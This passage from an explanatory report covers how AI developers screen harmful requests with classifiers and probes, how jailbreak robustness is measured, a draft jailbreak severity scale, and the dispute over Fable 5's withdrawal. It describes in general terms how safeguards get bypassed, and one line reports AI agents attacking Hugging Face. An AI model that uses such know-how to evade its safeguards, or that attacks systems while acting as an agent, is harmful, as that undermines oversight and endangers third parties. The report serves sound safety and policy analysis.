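Instead, the developer can send only the 1,010 flagged requests to the larger classifier. If that classifier clears 95% of the harmless requests and catches nine of the ten malicious ones, the service blocks 50 harmless requests instead of 1,000, and the larger classifier processes only about 0.1% of the traffic. One malicious request still gets through, which is one reason to monitor afterwards.

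Since a flag at the first stage no longer leads to a refusal, the developer can also make that stage more sensitive to catch attacks it would otherwise miss. If it flagged 5% of all requests, the larger classifier would have to clear about 99.9% of them to keep wrongful refusals at 50. That is a high rate, but most of the additional requests would probably be easy to clear.

### The January 2026 successor

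Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned Anthropic's system along these lines in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The original output classifier checked answers without the question, so it could not distinguish whether an instruction to heat something gently for an hour came from a recipe or from instructions for making poison. They therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which processes the prompt first and then checks the answer against it as the model writes. The new classifier was harder to get past but needed 50% more computing power.

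A smaller classifier reduced the compute needed by screening all traffic first and passing roughly 10% of it to the main classifier. The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute per input, so the total was about 1/3 + 1/10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything. The smaller classifier accounted for 77% of this total, so any further large saving had to come from the first stage.

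They made that saving with a linear probe, which uses calculations the model has already done. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are weights, b is a constant, and a higher z means that harmful content is more likely. Calculating z takes very little computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

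A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so z is averaged over 16 tokens during training. Content then counts as harmful only if the score stays high for a while.

In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers gave more similar results, so pairing them helped less. However, probes flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifiers did, and developers generally have to retrain probes for each new model.

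The table compares the designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
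| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in the added computing, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at roughly 1% when the system protects Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original.

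Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but it measured the two rates differently. The older rate comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations and a chemical-weapons classifier, and the newer one from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 design refused 0.073% of traffic. The final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that, but slightly higher than those of the two intermediate systems.

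The red-teaming results are encouraging but rest on few discovered vulnerabilities. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the 2025 design. If the two systems were equally hard to break, a gap at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in these tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with a small classifier in front, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

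OpenAI's biology monitor also has two tiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first as a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a second system that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content.

OpenAI's first tier, a topic filter, has the simpler task because biology is probably easier to recognise than harm. A student's question about photosynthesis would go to the second tier, which would use extra computing power but not necessarily lead to a refusal. The topic filter seems less suitable for hacking, because a large share of requests to these models involves code. It could also fail if an attacker disguised a biology question as something else. Cunningham and colleagues do not compare the two systems' robustness or computing requirements, so it is hard to say which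 works better.

### The safety margin

A developer that is especially concerned about missing attacks can set its classifiers to allow only requests that look clearly safe. The classifiers then also block requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. This margin gives some protection against jailbreaks too, because an attacker who deceives the classifier only slightly may get through only requests that were nearly harmless anyway.

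Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Early data showed that at least 95% of sessions ran without switching to the weaker model, according to SecurityWeek. Up to 5% of sessions therefore had at least one switch, and a session can include many requests, so the 0.05% refusal rate for the weapons classifiers on Sonnet 4.5 is a poor guide to how often Fable 5's users were interrupted. After Anthropic closed the gap that had led to the model's withdrawal, its classifiers flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

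To decide where the margin should lie, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
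| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false positives |

The classes depend on how much a request helps attackers compared with defenders. Some prohibited activities also have legitimate uses. For example, defenders regularly practise hiding from security software, but Anthropic blocks help with this because it is so common in real attacks.

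Finding vulnerabilities is the hardest case. For example, a volunteer who maintains a small file-decompression program used by thousands of companies might give Fable 5 the code and ask whether a malicious file could take over a user's computer. An attacker could download the same public code and ask the same question.

Under Anthropic's rules, Fable 5 should help a defender find a security flaw if other widely available models could also find it, but not if only Fable 5 could. Anthropic reasons that attackers can already find the easy flaws, so helping defenders fix them is clearly worthwhile, while a flaw that no other model can find would be much more valuable to an attacker. Anthropic also blocks automatic exploit-writing, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch.

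This is a reasonable way to limit uplift, but it denies the maintainer help with the flaws she is least likely to find herself. It is also difficult to apply, because neither she nor the classifier can assess how obscure a flaw is until the model has started looking, and the right answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. If an equally capable model without safeguards appears six months later, she will have lost six months she could have used to fix the flaw before attackers found it. But if Fable 5 had helped everyone, an attacker might have found it on the first day.

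Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives a similar example from biology, the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked, including ordinary health questions. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%.

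The August update shows that a developer can reduce false positives without raising the classifier's threshold, which would have let through more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones. With better rules, the classifier can learn to tell the two apart. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research. It therefore also blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

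### Verified access for defenders

Wide safety margins greatly hinder defenders because their work looks so much like an attack. Fable 5's launch drew a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the model rerouted some questions to an older one, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Rerouting is milder than refusal because the user still gets an answer, but an analyst may need the stronger model for the task that triggers the classifier.

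Developers try to solve this by checking who their users are and loosening safeguards for those who pass. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
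| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer in early December |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

The maintainer could apply for Defense Access as an individual. She would need a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of her security work, and might have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm that wanted Red Team Access would need evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. It would also need to confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use.

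Verified customers still face restrictions. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in all tiers, and warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work. It normally stores participants' conversations, although some organisations with an existing exemption can keep zero retention. It also requires participants to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access on 15 December. Shorter-lived keys should limit the damage if someone steals one from a verified customer.

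Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as a route to advanced capabilities. OpenAI has a similar approach to cybersecurity. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it planned to widen access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme, which would run alongside its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

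Such programmes move much of the difficulty from judging requests to judging people. The Frontier Model Forum points out that applicants can fabricate credentials, people change jobs, and legitimate organisations sometimes employ criminals. Stricter checks would help, but they would also exclude more small organisations that lack the paperwork to prove their work is legitimate. Anthropic makes some allowance for this by letting a small testing firm without formal accreditation qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, advertises its services publicly, employs at least two certified testers and can show recent work.

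A company also needs to apply before anything goes wrong, because if it discovers an intruder on a Friday night, it can't wait two days for approval. Until it is approved, it can use the public models to review alerts and fix known flaws, but they may refuse to analyse the intruder's malware. Anthropic lists taking malware apart as a benign use that Fable 5 should allow, yet in October it still warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis for users outside the programme. If the company hires a security firm, that firm needs a further approval, which takes about a week, before it can use its access for clients.

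Some defenders may not qualify for access. In October Anthropic said it considers the legal environment an organisation works in, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions against diversion are sensible, but a hospital in an excluded country could face the same attackers as everyone else and have only the public model to help it.

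## How jailbreak defences are tested and jailbreaks graded

Testers usually report the strength of a jailbreak defence in one of three ways: the share of a fixed set of attacks that gets through, the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, or what outsiders submit to a bug bounty. A model can do very well on one measure and badly on another, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did in 2026.

### Fixed sets of attacks

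The easiest way to compare models is to test them all with the same attacks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes such a test, run in July 2026 by FAR.AI, an AI security nonprofit. FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, combined them at random into 1,000 attacks and designed 500 more with expert guidance. It then tried all 1,500 on each of four models, using harmful requests about hacking, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called an attack universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one of these areas.

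| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The gap is far too large to be due to chance. xAI and Google could probably close much of it, since FAR.AI used public techniques that other developers already block. FAR.AI has also published a minimum standard for safeguards, and stresses that a model meeting it may still be insecure.

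If none of 1,500 attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 0.2%. But a determined attacker will change his next prompt after each refusal rather than work through a fixed list. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, using four families of automated attack. Both models resisted most attempts, and most of the successes came from adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's responses. Training a model on published techniques can also improve its score without making it more resistant to new ones.

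A simple success rate also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. If 10 of 1,000 prompts succeed, they might be 10 different tricks that each got one answer, or a single trick that worked on all 10 questions someone tried it on. The rate is 1% either way, but in the second case the attacker could get more answers with the same trick. FAR.AI avoids this problem by counting universal jailbreaks, but that count leaves out an attack that works on 70% of requests.

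### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) times how long experts take to jailbreak a system using attacks they invent themselves. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), it compared two leading AI systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system and more than seven hours in the newer one. In a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

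AISI found similarly large differences between systems and subjects at about the same time.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Older and newer system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two providers' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
| Non-biological and biological requests, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
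| Open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The 40-fold figure is easy to over-interpret because it compares only two systems, which AISI does not name, in the subject that developers defend most heavily. Also, a publicly known attack worked on the older system, whereas the newer one required a new and complex attack. The 10 minutes for the older system therefore mostly measure how long it takes to find and apply a known attack. If the developer had blocked that one attack, the time might have risen to an hour or more without any deeper improvement in the system's defences.

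The differences between providers are more informative, since they show what developers could already do at the time. AISI attributes them mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In AISI's comparison, scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks from a public competition. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, also concludes in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that gains in safety come from engineering work and not from greater intelligence.

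The time needed to find a jailbreak depends on the expert. Someone who broke a similar system last week will probably be faster, and two equally good testers may take very different amounts of time because of luck. Expert hours also only measure the time to the first success, so they don't show how many other jailbreaks exist. Once someone has found a jailbreak, another person may be able to copy it in seconds. AISI also warns that a model that complies may still give wrong answers, or answers that a novice couldn't use.

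Even so, the delay has some value. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop such an attack. An attacker who spends seven hours sending suspicious prompts also gives the developer more chances to notice and ban him, a risk that authorised testers presumably don't face.

In April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times afterwards, but AISI could not verify the final version. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI described the released safeguards as its strongest so far.

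AISI's published jailbreak times aren't enough to tell whether defences improved between 2025 and 2026, because they don't include the same subject at both dates. The seven hours in 2025 were for biology, and the six hours in 2026 were for hacking. The non-biological request in AISI's 2025 comparison took only 10 minutes. If hacking was about as poorly defended in 2025 as that request, six hours is a large improvement.

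Later results are less precise. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's model card for Fable 5. According to the card, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's system card. As of 23 November 2026, AISI's list of red-team posts included no newer post on jailbreak times.

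GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks, although AISI had repeatedly broken its safeguards before launch. Both results can be correct, because AISI's experts could invent attacks that were not on any public list, and OpenAI had fixed the ones they reported. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.6*, also reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single chip. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. FAR.AI's result is useful for checking whether published attacks still work, while AISI's is the better guide to what a skilled and patient attacker could do.

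### Bug bounties and automated red-teaming

By 2025 Anthropic's bug bounty offered substantial rewards for universal jailbreaks. In mid-2026 the company added a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, hosted on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. Hundreds of participants may have ideas that a small team of experts would miss, and they can keep trying for months.

A bounty only reveals the jailbreaks that people choose to report, and a criminal who finds one may prefer to use or sell it. The number of reports also depends on how much the developer pays and how many people are looking, so few reports could mean that the safeguards are strong or that participants have lost interest. If only universal jailbreaks earn money, few people will spend much time on a narrow one, even if it unlocks something dangerous. To catch some of the jailbreaks that go unreported,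 Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen log-ins.

Participants may also all miss the same kinds of attack. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's January 2026 classifier system, but AISI reported in February that automated attacks had since beaten the strongest defences. CNAS concludes that finding jailbreaks has become easier again.

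Anthropic met the red-teaming goal in its Roadmap by building its own automated attacker. In October 2026 it published a short comparison of the attacker with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Using the same eight forbidden questions and three generations of classifiers, Anthropic compared the attacker's result with the best human submission for each of the 24 pairs of question and classifier. The attacker did better on 23 and tied on one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

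The 24 pairs are not independent, because an attack that works on one generation may well work on the next. But counting each question only once still gives a clear result, because if the two methods were equally good, the automated system would do better on all eight questions only about 1 time in 256.

The comparison is weaker evidence of how dangerous the automated attacks are, because the system only had to beat the best human submission, which might have got very little out of the model. Anthropic has not published the absolute scores, though it plans a longer account. It also has not said whether the system had advantages that bounty participants lacked, such as access to the classifiers' scores or an unlimited number of attempts. The comparison covers only biological weapons, although the original goal also included chemical ones.

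The main benefit for defenders is speed. With a bounty, for example, engineers might learn of a new classifier's worst weakness two months after finishing it, when millions of people are already using it. The automated system could find it within two days, letting them add the successful attacks to the training examples and try again before release. They could also rerun old attacks on each new version to check that a fix hasn't reopened an earlier gap.

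The result is less reassuring about the classifiers themselves, because on all three generations, at least for the questions tested, an automated system found attacks at least as good as the best that hundreds of people had submitted. Anthropic's defences are improving if each new generation takes the system longer to break or reveals less when broken. If the system needs two days every time, retraining is only replacing old weaknesses with new ones. Anthropic must have the data to tell which is happening, since it tested all three generations in the same way, but its summary gives one range of times for all of them.

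Others can automate attacks too. Anthropic set the goal partly to stay ahead of state-sponsored teams, but a system that outperforms bounty participants may not outperform them. Anthropic has an advantage because it can attack a classifier before anyone else has access to it, while outsiders have to start after release and risk a ban.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The difficulty of finding a jailbreak is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. An expert might work for 40 hours and get only a textbook explanation, while a beginner might find, by luck, a prompt that produces working attacks. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026, it also proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale to grade the danger. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the scale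 is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts | Nothing that existing tools can't already do |
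| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack does it work? | Many | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | It is already public | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

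Capability gain depends on how much a jailbreak's output adds to the attacker's hacking ability, while ease of weaponisation depends on how little prompting skill the attacker needs. A jailbreak that requires a very skilled prompter but produces an attack that impresses professional hackers would score high on capability gain and low on ease. If a technique produces 50 supposed flaws and only an expert could tell which three are real, its capability gain is lower, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

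The scores are added together to give a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. For example, they might raise it if no repair is available soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

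If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if the technique is easy, public and works on everything. This makes sense because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does no extra harm, however many of them use it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old database attack explained in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

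Anthropic also works through an example in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, just before it became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw, so the capability gain would have been very large. But breadth would be zero if the technique worked only on this flaw, and discoverability would also be zero if a trusted researcher had found the technique and kept it quiet. The sum could then be fairly modest even though the flaw exposed much of the internet. Anthropic's draft gives a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to use the right to raise a level.

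If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell, the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

A jailbreak's level can therefore fall without anyone fixing it. Suppose a jailbreak lets Fable 5 find flaws that no other public model can find. If another company then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already get, and its level drops to CJS-0. The new level accurately measures the extra harm, but it means one careless company can make other companies' jailbreaks look harmless. It is unclear how to treat a rival model that can find the same flaws only after being jailbroken, which might cost an attacker $58 or take several days of expert work.

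Other scales compete with Anthropic's. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes an earlier system that scores jailbreaks on three factors, starting with "blast radius". CNAS proposes four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. All roughly match Anthropic's except depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a conversation or a long agent task. Depth is a useful addition because, as AISI's work on Fable 5 showed, extending a jailbreak from one exchange to agent tasks can take much longer than finding it. CNAS also wants the government to make the assessment, whereas Anthropic's draft doesn't specify who makes the final decision if a developer and an official disagree.

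### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The draft scale followed a dispute over a jailbreak. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials about a report describing how its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

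On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no immediate, reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. CNAS describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

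The government said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and officials treated it as a threat to national security. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the order would not have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The blog post *Fable 5 is back* (2026) cites a Tom's Hardware report in which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. An administration official said other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none was as capable as Mythos.

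Anthropic at first called the finding a possible narrow jailbreak for which it had received only "verbal evidence". A source at the company told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m. on Friday and given it 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. After reviewing the report, Anthropic said that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as part of their safety margin.

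Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She thinks all AI models need to be able to help defenders this way. CNAS, which took no side on how severe the jailbreak was, argued that jailbreaks will keep appearing and that the government needs a standing process to reproduce each one, test it on other companies' models and choose a proportionate response.

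On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% is a success rate on a fixed and very narrow set, covering only the technique that Amazon had described, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a new technique with the same aim.

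### Grading Amazon's jailbreak

On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak is CJS-0. Other models could do the same things, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops.

But Anthropic compared the outputs in Amazon's report, whereas the scale is meant to grade the technique. Amazon's researchers had only about two days between the public release and the call to the government, so the technique may be able to find harder flaws than the ones they found. A stronger test would check whether the technique lets Fable 5 find flaws that otherwise only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique did not expose any such ability, but the only comparison it describes uses the flaws in the report. It also does not say how much help the weaker models had. A model told to look for a flaw in the right file has an easier task than one that has to search a whole program.

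If the capability gain were even slightly above zero, the other three axes would count, and some might score high. The technique worked on more than one flaw, so it would score at least something for breadth. If Moussouris is right that the researchers asked ordinary questions, the technique needed little skill with AI models, which raises the score for ease of weaponisation. Attackers might also think of the same questions, which raises the score for discoverability, although Amazon had kept its report confidential. The ordinariness of the questions makes the jailbreak seem harmless to Moussouris, but it would make the jailbreak more severe on the scale unless the capability gain were exactly zero. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore move the rating by more than one level.

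The government may also have been judging the technique by what it could eventually extract from the model behind Fable 5's safeguards. Its officials compared Mythos with other models, which suggests that they were worried about this. The worry was reasonable on the first evening, when nobody had tested the technique widely, but it became less convincing as Anthropic, Amazon and the government examined the evidence over the next two weeks.

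A severity scale would have been of limited use on 12 June, because less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the government's letter. Nobody could have properly run the comparison with other models in that time, and capability gain can't be scored without it. In its draft, Anthropic promises to start preliminary repairs immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, once it has confirmed their severity. The company has also set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But the dispute was about what a developer should do before anyone has confirmed the severity, which the draft doesn't cover. CNAS lists several intermediate responses, such as patching the jailbreak or limiting access to users whose identity the company has checked. The government instead restricted access by nationality, which in practice cut off everyone.

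### What remains unsettled

The public still knows Amazon's report only through other people's descriptions. Amazon says it does not share the details of its discussions with governments, and Moussouris, the only outside expert Axios names as having read the report, received it from Anthropic. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5. If they used different techniques, Anthropic's tests on Amazon's findings might not cover those techniques.

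The two sides also disagree about Friday. Government sources say Anthropic would not act, while Anthropic's source says the company was given an order without an explanation. Both could be partly true, since officials and Anthropic had been talking for hours before the 1 p.m. call. The source does not say what Anthropic learned in those conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether it had enough information to fix anything.

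Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so this would be a striking concession about the old safeguards. But the claim comes from Anthropic, not from a published CAISI assessment.

It is also unclear why the government changed its mind. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on security assessments. Anthropic trained the new classifier during the same weeks. If weaker models could already do everything in Amazon's report, the classifier removed very little danger, and Anthropic's promises of cooperation probably mattered more. But if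 officials still thought the technique was dangerous, the classifier was the main reason for Fable 5's return, and users are accepting more interruptions to ordinary coding in exchange for real protection.

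## How outsiders judge the programmes

Outsiders' conclusions about a developer's safety work depend on what they can see. Raters read what the company publishes. Testers use the model itself, sometimes before release. Reviewers with inside access also see internal records and question staff. Regulators and courts can demand evidence that a company would prefer to keep private. But more access doesn't always make a judgement more useful. A rater can compare nine companies on the same terms, while a reviewer usually sees one or two, on terms negotiated with each.

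### Two ratings of published documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published the Summer 2026 edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public sources, and sent every company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven experts in machine learning and governance then graded the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area scores. On its scale, a B is worth 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0.

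| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
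| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute's text calls OpenAI's result a C+, but 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

Existential safety, the area concerned with systems that could match or exceed people, lowers every leading company's overall score. Without it, Anthropic would score roughly 2.9 and OpenAI roughly 2.4, and they would still rank first and second. The other areas cover near-term work unevenly. The risk assessment area includes tests of dangerous abilities, outside testing before release and bug bounties, and the current harms area includes benchmarks of how well models resist misuse. None of the 37 indicators is about threat intelligence, though the institute credits OpenAI with regularly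 reporting how it disrupts misuse.

The experts' comments are more useful than the letter grades. They found that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its own safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The experts received their evidence about five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the grades don't reflect that attack or the withdrawal of Fable 5.

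In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, scored 12 companies on their safety frameworks alone. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, divided into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For each criterion, a company scores between 0%, if its framework doesn't mention the matter, and 100%. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

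Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, although Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A company that copied the best answer to every criterion from the 12 frameworks would score 54%, which is three times the median of 18% but still well short of what Stelling and colleagues would expect from an established high-risk industry.

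Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company will accept. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the probability of harm they would accept, as well as its severity. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, includes a number of deaths and a cost but no acceptable probability. Without a stated probability, two companies' frameworks could contain the same promise to guard against an attack that would kill 1,000 people, even if one company accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 100 (ten expected deaths a year) and the other accepts 1 in 100,000 (one expected death a century).

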